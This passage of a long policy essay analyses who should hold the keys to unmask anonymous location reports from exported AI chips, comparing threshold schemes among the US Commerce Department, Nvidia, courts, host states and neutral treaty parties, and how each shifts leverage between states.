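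A late reply proves little, because a damaged cable may have forced the traffic onto a longer route. BIS therefore also times the replies to a server in Taipei. They arrive within 30 milliseconds, so the chips must be within 3,000 km of Taipei. Johor is more than 3,200 km away, so the chips have left the licensed site. They could be in Shanghai, or in Taiwan for repair. BIS needs the owner's name to find out, and opening one report should lead it to the licence for all 100 servers.

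If BIS holds the whole key, it can get the name overnight without anyone outside the bureau knowing. The request can stall only within the government, for instance if the White House doesn't want a scandal during trade talks with China, and then nobody else can open the report. The buyer has to trust the US government completely, because no outsider would know whether BIS had opened one report or all of them.

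If Nvidia has to contribute as well, the answer may take a few minutes longer, or much longer if the company's lawyers ask for more paperwork. Nvidia's staff would also learn of the request and could leak it. One of the men charged in the Super Micro case had co-founded that company and sat on its board. Tom's Hardware reports that the Taiwanese authorities have accused nine people associated with Nvidia, Super Micro and three other companies of arranging illegal exports. Scrambling the report would prevent a leak, but then Nvidia couldn't judge the request. The buyer gains an outside count of openings and some protection against theft, but still has to trust Washington, which could probably order Nvidia to contribute.

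The third mix adds a domestic court, so BIS, Nvidia and a judge must all agree. The judge could give advance approval to open any report that is marked "licensed for Malaysia" and fails the Taipei test twice. For this to work, each chip must sign its own test results, in the same words as every other chip that fails. BIS could then open the report on the second night. Without advance approval, the case would wait for a duty judge, who might send BIS back for more evidence. A few court staff would hear about the request, but nobody in Malaysia would.

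The buyer would have to trust American judges who hear only the government's side, unless the scheme provides an advocate for the other side. The court's approval also has to be part of the decryption itself. If the system only checked for a judge's order, a government that can command both BIS and Nvidia could have that check removed.

In the last mix, any two of BIS, Nvidia and the Malaysian government can open a report. BIS and Nvidia can open one without Malaysia, so a corrupt official in Kuala Lumpur can't block the request and need not hear about it. For the same reason, Malaysia can't use its share to restrain Washington as long as Washington can command Nvidia.

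Malaysia gains the power to open a report with Nvidia's help alone. It might well use this power, since its trade minister wants Nvidia's list of Malaysian buyers to help prevent unauthorised re-exports, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). The buyer would then have to trust three pairs of holders, any of which could unmask its chips.

Malaysia's record as a partner is mixed. Its customs officers seized 72 servers in June 2026 and another 30, falsely declared, at Kuala Lumpur's airport in October, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). But a police investigation that began in April 2025 was still under way 19 months later (The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026)). The law is also unclear.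 Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to re-export high-performance American AI chips, according to The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026), but The Rakyat Post writes that the government admits it lacks specific laws to stop physical re-exports.

A host may also refuse to help even when it isn't protecting anyone. Singapore prosecutes false declarations but says it does not enforce unilateral American export controls, according to Outlook India. If Singapore held the share, it could refuse on principle to help open a report.

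The table compares the four mixes and a fifth. The assumptions are again that a thief obtains each key with probability 0.1 and that each holder fails to contribute with probability 0.1, except that BIS always contributes because it makes the request.

| Who must agree | Chance that a thief gets enough keys | Justified openings that fail | Can Washington open alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | 10% | 0% | Yes |
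| BIS and Nvidia | 1% | 10% | Yes, if it can command Nvidia |
| BIS, Nvidia and a court | 0.1% | 19% | No, if the court is independent |
| Any two of BIS, Nvidia and Malaysia | 2.8% | 1% | Yes, if it can command Nvidia |
| BIS and two of three judges | 0.3% | 2.8% | No, if the court is independent |

The fifth mix, which leaves out Nvidia, suits export controls best. Requiring Nvidia's share makes theft harder but blocks one justified opening in ten, and it adds little restraint. Malaysia's share could restrain Washington only if Malaysia had a veto, which would also let a corrupt official protect a smuggler. Malaysia should instead get notice after the opening. BIS might want to give that notice within hours if more of the company's servers are still in Malaysia, since only Malaysian officers can seize them there.

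### Why not simply demand names?

BIS may not need a key at all. The Chip Security Act would let it demand the location and user of every exported chip, and Nvidia's monitoring software already collects serial numbers. If the Johor servers' reports included their identities, BIS would know the buyer as soon as the replies came late, without having to wait for a judge or protect a key from theft.

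One reply is that buyers would trust chips more if the chips reported anonymously, but the evidence for this is weak, especially for buyers with no other supplier. IFP, an American think tank, argues that hardware able to prove claims without exposing sensitive data would reduce distrust and make it feasible to export AI chips broadly. It compares such hardware to the odometer, which let sellers prove a used car's mileage. But IFP is arguing for research funding and offers no evidence from chip buyers, and it doesn't address who could undo the anonymity. China's complaint about the H20 shows that some governments object to tracking, but not that anonymous reports would satisfy them. At least one of Nvidia's partners in Southeast Asia was willing to accept monitoring by name if that helped customers get chips.

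Protection against theft is a better reason for making the reports anonymous. The 100 servers produce 36,500 reports a year. If the reports carry names, anyone who steals the database can see when the company added or moved machines and, if the reports cover activity, when it was probably training a model. If they are anonymous, the thief also needs the keys held by BIS and the court. Hackers have broken into BIS and into the Commerce Secretary's email, so the danger is real, though no theft of chip location records seems to have become public. Even with anonymous reports, a thief could still learn from the chip registry where each chip is supposed to be. Anonymity therefore adds little protection if the reports contain only locations, and much more if they also cover activity.

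Anonymous reports might also be easier for allies to accept. The European Union insisted on checks before sharing bank data with the US Treasury, which suggests that some allies want limits on what Washington can see. Malaysia, by contrast, wants more names from Nvidia. It has also told data centres that use advanced chips to follow the new American rules, The Rakyat Post reports. Nobody seems to have offered an ally the choice between named and anonymous reports.

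The objection holds for simple location checks on buyers who will accept monitoring to get chips, because named reports would be faster and cheaper. Anonymous reports, with a court that decides when to unmask a chip, are worth the trouble where local law forbids sending a named inventory to Washington, or where BIS wants information about activity that operators would refuse to report under their own names.

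### Silent chips

A chip that is switched off, in storage or offline sends no report, as El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* points out. The invented case therefore depends on a careless smuggler, or on chips that must report to keep working. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes offline licensing, which could be used to force chips to report. The chip uses up a licence as it computes, and slows down or stops when the licence runs out. If renewal required a location report, smugglers would find it much harder to use their chips without revealing where they are. But this would be close to the kill switch that Nvidia says its chips should not have.

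Without such a mechanism, BIS has to notice that reports are missing. Suppose 40 companies hold licences for Malaysia and one night 100 fewer reports arrive. BIS would have to ask all 40 to account for their chips, which would alert the smuggler among them. If the reports were named, BIS could identify the company without warning it. Marking each report with a licence number would also allow this, but it would reveal the operator and hide only which of its machines had signed.

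Even an anonymous count would show when chips disappeared, whereas an occasional inspection shows only that they were there that day. In one case that CNAS describes, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China. If the chips reported daily, BIS would know which night they stopped, and customs officers could search outgoing freight while the chips might still be at the airport.

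Chips can report from a permitted place and still belong to owners that export controls are meant to exclude. Aivres, a Californian server company, shared its Chinese parent's name, Inspur, until the United States blacklisted Inspur-related firms in 2023. It reportedly exported at least $5.6 billion of chips to Southeast Asia, all to two companies in Malaysia, one of them Megaspeed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned*. CBS News reported the Chinese ownership, which a location report would not have shown.

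### Stolen signing keys

A stolen signing key can be worse than a missing report because BIS keeps receiving reports that look normal. CNAS warns that commercial chip security generally isn't designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. If the smuggler extracted the signing keys from all 100 servers and loaded them into one small computer in Johor, that computer could answer queries from Singapore within 3 milliseconds. BIS would receive 100 reports on time every day while the servers ran in Shanghai. The computer would stand in for the real servers, as the relabelled dummy servers did in the Super Micro case.

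A copied key can also lead to a false accusation. If a smuggler uses a key copied from an honest company's chip to send a report from China, unmasking the sender will identify the honest company. The counting method from direct anonymous attestation would detect some copies, but not one whose original chip had stopped reporting.

Hardware fingerprints may eventually help. El Español describes an experiment that derived unique identifiers for Nvidia H200 chips from tiny manufacturing differences. A signature that depended on these differences would be harder to produce elsewhere, unless an attacker could also copy the fingerprint.

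For now the surest test is a visit. An inspector could disconnect the building from the internet, give all the servers a heavy calculation at once and time the answers, because one small computer couldn't answer as fast. This works only if the inspector turns up. *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* (Scannell, 2026) reports an allegation that one auditor in the Super Micro case was away at entertainment paid for by the front company, while one of the defendants sent the auditor photos and videos of the dummy servers.

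## Which mix suits a treaty between rival states?

A government enforcing its own export law can stay in charge of every case, with a court to restrain it, but no rival would accept that in a treaty. Suppose the United States and China agree to cap the number of AI chips each may run and to keep them all at declared sites. Either could accuse the other or break the agreement itself. If both can veto unmasking, a violator can block the unmasking of its own chips. If either can open reports alone, it can use the treaty to gather intelligence from inside the other's data centres. Other holders must therefore decide disputes between them, and the two sides must agree on those holders before either knows which of them will be accused.

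### Who approves the firmware

Proposals for verifying AI treaties come closest to this problem when they discuss who may approve a chip's software. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe how a "verifier" could check a "prover", the party that must show its compliance. The verifier may be a rival government or a third party. They expect provers to trust a third party's good faith more readily, but it would take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence services. They leave open which organisations should act as verifiers.

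They do suggest how the parties could take control of a chip from its manufacturer. A chip with secure boot carries the public half of a signing key and runs only system software signed with the secret half, which the manufacturer normally holds. If the verifier doesn't trust the manufacturer, it may be feasible to revoke that key and give a chosen verifier the power to approve software. In the simplest case, the manufacturer would sign one last update that makes the chip accept only software signed with the verifier's key.

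The transfer doesn't prove that the manufacturer has given up control, because the chip might also accept a second, hidden key. Baker and colleagues therefore discuss scanning sample chips layer by layer to check the design. The verifier also inherits the manufacturer's power to replace the opening key through a firmware update. Under a treaty between rivals, the chip should require a signature from each side.

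*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes much the same. Its "flexHEG" is a security processor that shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and can verify or restrict what the chip does. Every member of a small group of major states would have to sign each firmware update. Updates would expire after perhaps three months, so that nobody could stay on old rules for long. A majority could extend the current version, so that one state couldn't shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

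A veto works better for firmware changes than for openings. If a state vetoes a firmware change, the chips keep running under rules that everyone already accepted, whereas vetoing an opening keeps the other states from learning what they most need to know. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from 2025, assigns chip tracking to a technical body whose decisions any member of an Executive Council can veto. If an opening counted as such a decision, a council member could block the unmasking of its own chips.

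Aarne and Petrie's voting rules cover firmware updates and operating licences, not unmasking. One reason may be that users in their verification scheme always know what they are verifying and can refuse, whereas an opening key removes that choice. The secret key that concerns Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, is the one a chip uses to sign its own location, not an opening key.

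### Does a treaty need anonymous chips?

Rivals could exchange lists of their chips by name. Baker and colleagues consider a list of data centres less sensitive than information about what runs in them. They concede that an enemy could use such a list to choose military targets, but the same risk didn't stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

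Aarne and Petrie would also keep a registry of which actor owns each chip and, ideally, where it is, so that inspectors can pick chips at random and check them for tampering. If both rivals could read that registry, they would learn little more by unmasking a chip.

Anonymous reports are therefore worth the trouble only if the rivals can't read each other's full lists, or if the reports also cover activity. A treaty might keep rivals from reading the full lists by having each state deposit its list with a neutral body, which would look up one entry at a time. The examples below assume this arrangement.

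### Seven shares

The United States and China could each hold two opening shares, and three neutral states could hold one each. With a threshold of five, a rival acting without the other needs all three neutrals to open a report. With a threshold of four, it needs only two neutrals, but the two rivals can open a report together without any neutral.

| Threshold | Smallest groups that can open | Smallest groups that can block |
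|---|---|---|
| 5 of 7 | A rival and all three neutrals; both rivals and one neutral | A rival and one neutral; all three neutrals; both rivals |
| 4 of 7 | A rival and two neutrals; both rivals | A rival and two neutrals; both rivals |

A state needs n − k + 1 votes to block a k-of-n decision, not the n − k that Aarne and Petrie give. With two shares, China therefore needs one neutral to refuse with it when the threshold is five.

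Suppose the United States accuses China, and China refuses to contribute. Suppose also that each neutral independently supports a justified request with probability 0.9 and an unjustified one with probability 0.1, whether through pressure, theft or bad judgement. At a threshold of five, a justified opening succeeds with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. At a threshold of four, the probability is

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972

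The table adds a threshold of three for comparison, and shows what happens if one neutral always takes a side.

| Threshold | Justified openings that fail | The same, if one neutral always backs China | Unjustified openings that succeed | The same, if one neutral always backs the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27% | 100% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 4 | 2.8% | 19% | 2.8% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1% | 27% | 100% |

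Four is the only threshold that prevents either rival from abusing the scheme by winning over a single neutral. If the threshold is five, a violator can block unmasking with the help of one neutral. If it is three, that same help lets a rival use the scheme to gather intelligence.

A simple model by Aarne and Petrie helps to show how many failed openings a treaty could survive. A state compares the value of keeping the agreement, set at 1, with the value of breaking it first and starting a race. Winning the race is worth U, while losing it or ending in catastrophe is worth nothing. If c is the chance of catastrophe and w the first mover's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, the state keeps the agreement as long as

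U × (1 − c) × w < 1

With their example values of U = 1.5 and c = 0.1, the violator's chance of winning, w, has to stay below 0.74. Suppose a violator has a 55% chance of winning if the others can unmask its chips promptly and a 90% chance if they can't. If a fraction f of justified openings fails, then w = 0.55 × (1 − f) + 0.9 × f, which stays below 0.74 if f is less than about 54%. A threshold of four keeps f below that limit even with one hostile neutral, but a threshold of five does not.

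The result depends heavily on U. If winning is worth twice as much as keeping the agreement, w must stay below 0.56, and fewer than 2% of justified openings can fail. A threshold of four then misses that limit even if the neutrals are honest. Aarne and Petrie call their model simplistic, and it leaves out the risk that China would never sign a treaty whose low threshold lets the United States open reports so easily. States also have other ways to catch a violator, so a violation can still be discovered if an opening fails.

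### When the accused stands aside

Barring China from taking part when it is accused doesn't change these figures, because they are already based on China refusing. At a threshold of five, each of the four remaining states has a veto. At a threshold of four, only the United States has one, because the three neutrals have too few shares to open a report without it. That could matter if a neutral accused China while the United States was in trade talks and preferred not to pursue the case.

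If the accuser stands aside too, as in the arms-control treaties, the three neutrals don't hold enough shares to meet either threshold. Lowering the threshold for such cases doesn't work, because any group that can open one report can open them all. If two neutrals were enough whenever both rivals stood aside, those two could open every report at any time without telling either rival.

A separate key for each state's chips avoids this problem. When a state declares a chip, the chip starts encrypting its identity for that state's key. The state holds no share in its own key. For Chinese chips, the United States and the three neutrals might hold one share each, with a threshold of three. The United States would still need two neutrals, so the chances of failure and abuse would be the same as with four of seven. But the three neutrals could also act without the United States.

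Each signature would reveal which state had declared the chip, but a treaty that caps each state's chips has to count them by state anyway. The arrangement is also visibly mutual, since the United States would give up any say over its own chips on the same terms. That might matter to Beijing. Fudan University has published a commentary criticising the American review of foreign data centres as largely "one-way transparency".

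Separate keys for each country's chips work less well when chips cross borders. If a chip declared by Malaysia ends up in a secret Chinese data centre, Malaysia holds no share of the key needed to unmask it, but China may hold one and so learn of the request. A chip lawfully sold to another country also needs its firmware switched to a new opening key. A rival that must approve every firmware change could hold up the sale, so the parties would need to approve such switches in advance.

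### Protecting everyone else

With a single key and a threshold of four, Washington and Beijing could together unmask a chip in India or France without asking any neutral party. The two rivals may not mind this flaw. It does no harm when the chip is in one of their own countries, since the accused side has agreed to the unmasking.

One remedy is to require an international agency's share in every opening. If the agency fails to contribute one time in ten, the proportion of justified openings that fail rises from 2.8% to 12.5%. Dividing its share among five officials, any three of whom can use it, lowers this to 3.6%. But all five officials work for one director-general, whom a powerful member may be able to remove.

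Changing the weights avoids the need for an agency. If each rival holds three of the twelve shares, each neutral holds two, and opening a report takes seven, then any three of the five states can open one, as long as at least one of them is a rival. The two rivals hold only six shares between them, as do the three neutrals, so neither group can open a report alone.

| Rule | Justified openings that fail | Unjustified openings that succeed | Can the two rivals open alone? |
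|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 shares | 2.8% | 2.8% | Yes |
| 4 of 7 and an agency | 12.5% | 0.3% | No |
| 4 of 7 and an agency with a divided share | 3.6% | 0.02% | No |
| 7 of 12 shares | 2.8% | 2.8% | No |

Unlike the new weights, the agency adds protection against abuse, but only if it is independent of the accuser. Otherwise, the rate of unjustified openings goes back to 2.8%.

### A yearly limit

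*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that someone could misuse verification mechanisms to cause harm. Limiting the number of openings would reduce the damage. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each state's firmware-signing key in a secure device that numbers everything it signs. A similar device could hold an opening share, count how often the share is used, and stop working after 100 uses in a year.

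That is still a lot of openings. Suppose China has 200 data centres of equal size and the United States manages to open 100 reports chosen at random. The number of different sites it would expect to find is

200 × (1 − (199/200)¹⁰⁰) ≈ 79

With ten openings, it would find about ten. A low limit protects the map much better and gives a state a reason to repeat a location test before using up an opening.

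Under this limit, a rival could use up the neutrals' allowances. In the seven-share scheme with a threshold of four, 100 American openings would take 200 of the neutrals' 300 contributions, leaving China enough for only 50. Each state should therefore have its own allowance of requests. A violator could also waste its accuser's allowance by delaying the replies of harmless chips to make them look suspicious. The neutrals could restore that allowance if they found the delays were deliberate.

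### Answers instead of names

A state often doesn't need to know which chip sent a report. To check a cap, it needs a count. At an inspected site, it needs to know whether every chip is on the declared list, which the chips can prove without anyone opening a signature. When a state declares a chip, the treaty's issuer could admit the chip to a second group, made up only of declared chips. A valid signature from this group would then show that the chip that signed is on the list.

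Suppose an inspector visits a hall of 10,000 chips. She cuts the hall's outside connections so that declared chips elsewhere can't sign for chips inside it. She then sends every chip the same base number, as in direct anonymous attestation, and asks for a signature. If 10,000 different values come back, every chip in the hall is on the list. If only 9,990 come back, ten chips are broken or undeclared, and she can walk over to them. She doesn't learn in either case which entries on the list belong to this hall.

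A suspicious report from an unknown place is harder, because the answer depends on who sent it. Baker and colleagues describe computers that both sides could secure. The verifier supplies and guards the hardware so that it can trust the result, while the prover controls what leaves the room. For an opening, the machine would take the holders' contributions and China's encrypted list, identify the chip, look it up, and output only "pass" or "fail". The prover can check beforehand that the program outputs nothing else, which leaves little room for leaks. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar idea for measuring training, in which chips would combine their records into a claim such as "less than X" without revealing the exact amount.

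Whether one word is enough depends on whom the treaty holds responsible. If a state answers for every chip on its territory, the others can confront Beijing with a signed report from an undeclared chip in Shenzhen without knowing its serial number. If a declared Chinese chip reports from the wrong place, the machine could send the chip's name and a deadline for explaining to China alone. China already has the name, and its rivals would learn nothing new. But China would also learn that someone had noticed, which is a drawback if its government moved the chip.

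Someone outside the accused state does need the name to trace how a chip got where it is. A chip in a hidden data centre may have come from an American cloud company, a Malaysian reseller or a Chinese ministry, and knowing only that it is undeclared doesn't show which. Inspectors also need the name if they want to visit the site that lost the chip. A treaty could therefore make the yes-or-no answer the normal procedure and allow the name to be revealed only after a "no" that the host state has failed to explain.

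Neither method helps with chips that never report. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that Beijing wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat while American companies obey. A government planning to cheat wouldn't connect its hidden chips to a reporting system. Baker and colleagues would look for such chips by tracking them from the factory, interviewing staff and using national intelligence. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, presented as illustrative and published to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also relies partly on insiders, and its *Article X* protects whistleblowers who report concealed chips or undeclared data centres. A sceptic could fairly reply that whistleblowing is much more dangerous in China than in the United States.

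### Are there any neutral states?

All the figures for seven shares assume three neutrals who judge independently. Petrie and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to find a third party that every major power trusts, and they propose their security processor partly as a substitute. A processor can calculate a result that both sides accept. It could also hold an opening share, but whoever approves its firmware would then decide how it uses that share.

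Cold War history suggests that rivals who can't agree on neutrals divide the seats on a supervisory body between their two sides. The Korean armistice of 1953 defined neutral nations as those whose forces had not fought in the war. One side nominated Sweden and Switzerland to supervise the truce, and the other nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. For Vietnam in 1954, the powers settled on Canada and Poland, one from each camp, with non-aligned India as chair.

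In the seven-share scheme, one of the three neutrals could easily end up always siding with the United States and another with China. At a threshold of five, neither rival could then ever unmask the other's chips, and at a threshold of three, either could do so whenever it liked. At a threshold of four, the third neutral would decide every disputed case alone. If it errs one time in ten, it will block 10% of justified requests to unmask a chip and approve 10% of unjustified ones.

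More neutral states would reduce errors. Suppose five states held the power and an accuser had to win over three. Each rival could choose one friend, and the two could agree on the other three. With its friend's support, the accuser would need two of the three neutrals, and both error rates would fall back to 2.8%. But the rivals would have to agree on three states instead of one.

Few candidates look safe from both American and Chinese influence. Singapore trades heavily with both countries, but it also hosts data centres full of American chips, and Nvidia's partners and customers there have come under investigation. India has a disputed border with China. Brazil sells much of its soya and iron ore to China and needs American licences for the best chips. Switzerland has a reputation for neutrality, but the CIA secretly co-owned the Swiss cipher-machine maker Crypto AG. None of this rules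 a country out, since a state that depends on both rivals may be as even-handed as one that depends on neither. But the parties should know what either rival could threaten each neutral state with.

Governments would also need officials who can negotiate all this. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that American and Chinese talks on AI safety are vulnerable to suspicion over intent, access, verification and relative advantage. It adds that a lack of bureaucratic capacity may be the more immediate obstacle, because neither country has mature institutions for the task.

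### Chips that a rival designed

Even neutral share holders can't help if one side built the chips to leak their own names or sign false reports. Aarne and Petrie see three ways to get security hardware that both sides trust. The rivals could review an existing design, design a new one together, or each build a part that checks the other's.

Reviewing an existing design is the quickest, but reviewers may miss a subtle weakness that the designer put there on purpose. In a joint design, each side has to justify every choice to the other, which makes such a weakness harder to hide. Either way, the parties still have to watch the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random sample of perhaps one finished device in 1,000. If 1,000 devices are compromised, the chance that at least one lands in the sample is

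1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Testing three in 1,000 raises this to 95%. Both figures assume that the testers recognise a compromised device when they see one.

In the third approach, every message passes through two security processors, one from each bloc, and the device locks down if their outputs differ. A hidden back door in one is useless unless the other has the same one. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this might raise the overhead from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost, but they leave the details open. Two correct anonymous signatures on the same report normally differ because each contains fresh random numbers, so the processors would have to generate those numbers together for their outputs to match.

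The lockdown is more worrying because an American processor in a Chinese data centre could be made to produce a wrong output and shut down the machine. For an opening scheme, it would be safer if a mismatch only invalidated the report. The other side would see that a report was missing and could ask about it, but the chip would keep computing.

None of this can be added to the silicon of chips already in use. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million Nvidia H100s would cost $120 billion, and say it is possible but unproven that present chips are secure enough. They see more promise in separate monitoring devices vetted by both sides, since some versions could be attached to existing machines. Such a device could also sign the anonymous reports, so neither side would have to trust the other's AI chips to do it. But it would prove only its own location, so inspectors would have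 to check that nobody had detached it and moved the chips.

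## How does each mix shift leverage among states?

Hardware that both sides trust would stop a rival from faking reports, but it wouldn't make the states equal, because some could use or refuse an opening to much greater effect than others. Political scientists call this advantage weaponised interdependence. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines it as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

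### Seeing and cutting off

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that global networks for money, data and goods tend to concentrate in a few hubs, partly because newcomers connect where most others already are. Businesses build the hubs for efficiency, but states can use them to read the information that passes through, which the paper calls the panopticon effect, or to cut others off, which it calls the chokepoint effect. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, it threatened foreign firms that might have no presence in America. The threat worked largely because those firms depended on a financial network in which the United States is central.

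To gather information through a hub or exclude other states from it, a state needs legal or physical control over the hub and domestic institutions that can give it orders. A state may therefore have one power without the other. According to Farrell and Newman, the United States can both read financial messages and exclude countries from the network, as long as its allies agree. On the internet, it can gather information without its allies' consent but has no institutions for cutting other states off.

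A state that can open reports alone gains some power of surveillance, but only over the chips that report. What anyone can do with a name depends on their other powers. BIS can refuse the named company a licence. An international agency can publish the name or report it to its council, but a trustee can usually do neither. The United States can also punish without knowing any names, as it did in November 2026 when it began requiring licences for the most advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries.

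An opening share would therefore mainly help Washington target its punishments better. If an opened report showed that a Chinese ministry had smuggled Nvidia chips, Washington would learn something valuable, but it already forbids the sale and so would have little new to threaten. It could still revoke a Malaysian reseller's licence. The inference is that American openings would put more new pressure on third countries than on China.

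Even a small state can gain leverage by opening an embarrassing report and offering to keep quiet in return for a favour. The offer works only if that state alone knows the operator's name, so sending each result to a single state protects the operator's privacy but makes blackmail easier.

### The price of consent

A state whose share others need can trade its consent for something unrelated, such as an export licence or a tariff cut. Suppose an opening is worth 10 to Washington, in arbitrary units, and Malaysia would lose 2 by helping, through lower investment and trouble with Beijing. If nobody else can supply the missing share, any compensation worth between 2 and 10 leaves both governments better off than they would be without the opening. If they split the gain of 8 equally, Malaysia receives compensation worth 6.

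If Singapore could supply the share instead and would lose 3 by doing so, Malaysia could no longer charge more than about 3. But if Beijing would lose 15 from exposure, it could outbid Washington for Malaysia's refusal, though it would then have to pay Singapore to refuse too. Having several interchangeable holders therefore reduces what a state must pay to get a chip opened and increases what a state must pay to block it.

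In the seven-share scheme with a threshold of four, Washington needs two of the three neutrals. At first, all three may compete to help. But if Beijing wins over one, the other two become indispensable and can each demand much more. So even without enough refusals to block an opening, Beijing can make Washington concede more to get one.

Court orders can limit this trade. A trustee that must apply its share to every valid order can't bargain over its cooperation without openly breaking the rule. A government with discretion can always find a technical reason for delay, then cooperate in return for a concession that nobody has to record.

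Washington and Beijing already bargain over chips together with other goods. Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental* reports that China's Ministry of Commerce threatened countermeasures after the November rule, and that the truce on rare-earth exports expires on 10 January 2027. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, an economist advised Beijing to hold off on new rare-earth controls while it negotiated to prevent further chip curbs. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, an aggregator's version of a news report, says American media reported that Trump had put off tougher chip limits. Asked about divisions in his administration, Trump said one wouldn't want to insult China just before arriving there.

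These deals were about general rules, and none of the reports mentions a trade over a single smuggling case. Governments would probably treat openings the same way if an opening could embarrass the host of a summit, though this is an inference. The exporting government can also make such a trade by agreeing not to open a report that it could open alone.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that a mutual veto over AI development could help lagging states persuade leading ones to slow down or share technology, without anyone having to use the veto regularly. A veto over openings would be weaker, because refusing an opening stops an investigation but leaves the rival's data centres running.

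### Renewing the key

The power to change the list of holders is probably the strongest of all over time. It can be used whenever an agreement replaces its opening key, which reopens the question of who holds shares and how many are enough.

Leverage in that negotiation depends on what happens if it fails. If the old key stays in force, its current holders can wait. If chips keep reporting but no one can unmask them, delay helps a state with something to hide. If the chips stop working, delay does the most harm to the state that relies on them most, and a state with plenty of other chips can hold out longer.

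Aarne and Petrie discuss how, if firmware expires, a state could refuse to sign the next version until the others made concessions. This would be especially dangerous if the state had secretly freed its own chips from the restrictions, since only its rivals' chips would then shut down. Even if a majority can extend the current version, when there are only three signing states, two of them could block the extension and make demands of the third.

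An opening key allows a milder default, in which the chips keep computing if talks fail. The old key could stay in force for six more months, and the chips could then switch to anonymous reports that nobody can open. A state that likes the present key holders would lose them if it delayed a deal past that point. A state that wants no reports opened would have to accept that they could still be opened during those six months.

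States can also offer shares as rewards. Washington might offer the United Arab Emirates a share in return for stricter rules on Chinese tenants in its data centres, and Beijing might make a similar offer to Malaysia. For firmware, Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act together as one approver. Several Southeast Asian hosts could likewise hold one opening share jointly and vote on how to use it, which would make each of them harder to pressure.

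### Who gains under each mix

The table compares four mixes for Nvidia's chips, so the exporter is the United States. In the second, the exporter and the host must both agree to open a report. In the third, an agency's staff hold the key and a council of member states must approve its use. In the fourth, any three of five neutral trustees can open a report once a court has ordered it. All the entries are inferences from these rules and each state's present position.

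| | Exporter alone | Exporter and host | Agency with a council | Neutral trustees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Opens any report, and can trade away a case | Needs the host's consent | Needs votes, and can press members for them | No say in individual cases |
| China | No say | A veto at home, but only influence over other hosts | Needs votes, and can press members for them | No say in individual cases |
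| Malaysia, Singapore | No say | Can sell consent, but both rivals will press them | Votes that both rivals want | Little to sell, and less pressure |
| Gulf states | No say, but can bargain before buying | Can sell consent, with more money to resist pressure | Votes that both rivals want | Little to sell, and less pressure |
| Taiwan, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea | No say, but control supplies | A veto only over chips they host | Votes, though probably none for Taiwan | Could propose trustees |

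The United States loses access to names as the mixes go from left to right, but it can refuse export licences under all of them. Neutral trustees would therefore treat Washington and Beijing alike without making them equally powerful. China can threaten to withhold rare earths, but doing so would cost its own exporters money and affect far more than AI chips.

A host veto would protect China's own data centres. It would protect smuggling routes less, because a chip bound for China may send its last report from Malaysia, and Beijing would then have to persuade the Malaysian government to use its veto.

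Malaysia and Singapore gain most from the second mix, at least on paper. But the United States may not license the next shipment to a host that often refuses unmasking requests, and a host that often agrees may lose Chinese business. A small state might reasonably prefer that trustees decide, because it then can't be punished for the decision. The Gulf states could bear more pressure. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are planning very large data centres and can offer investment in return for better terms, but they also depend on American licences and military protection.

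The supply-chain states control chokepoints in production but cannot see where the finished chips go. Taiwan makes most advanced AI chips, the Netherlands and Japan make the machines that chip factories need, and South Korea makes much of the fast memory. As of December 2025, Huawei's 910C processor still used memory from SK Hynix and Samsung, according to ServerNews' *Cambricon Technologies утроит выпуск ИИ-чипов, чтобы заместить ускорители NVIDIA в Китае* (2025).

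Washington wants to direct some of this power itself. The Match Act, another bill attached to the defence package, would press allies to restrict sales and maintenance of chipmaking equipment for China, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Eastland reports that American officials would first negotiate with key allies and then impose the controls extraterritorially. She adds that the Dutch company ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China. The Netherlands could ask for a council seat or an opening share in return for lost sales, though there is no sign that it has.

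Taiwan would probably have more influence in an arrangement between exporters than in a global body. Its factories make it a natural choice to help supervise the issuing of credentials, but Beijing regards it as part of China and would almost certainly oppose letting it join an international agency. Taiwan belongs to neither the IAEA nor the OPCW.

### Leaving for other chips

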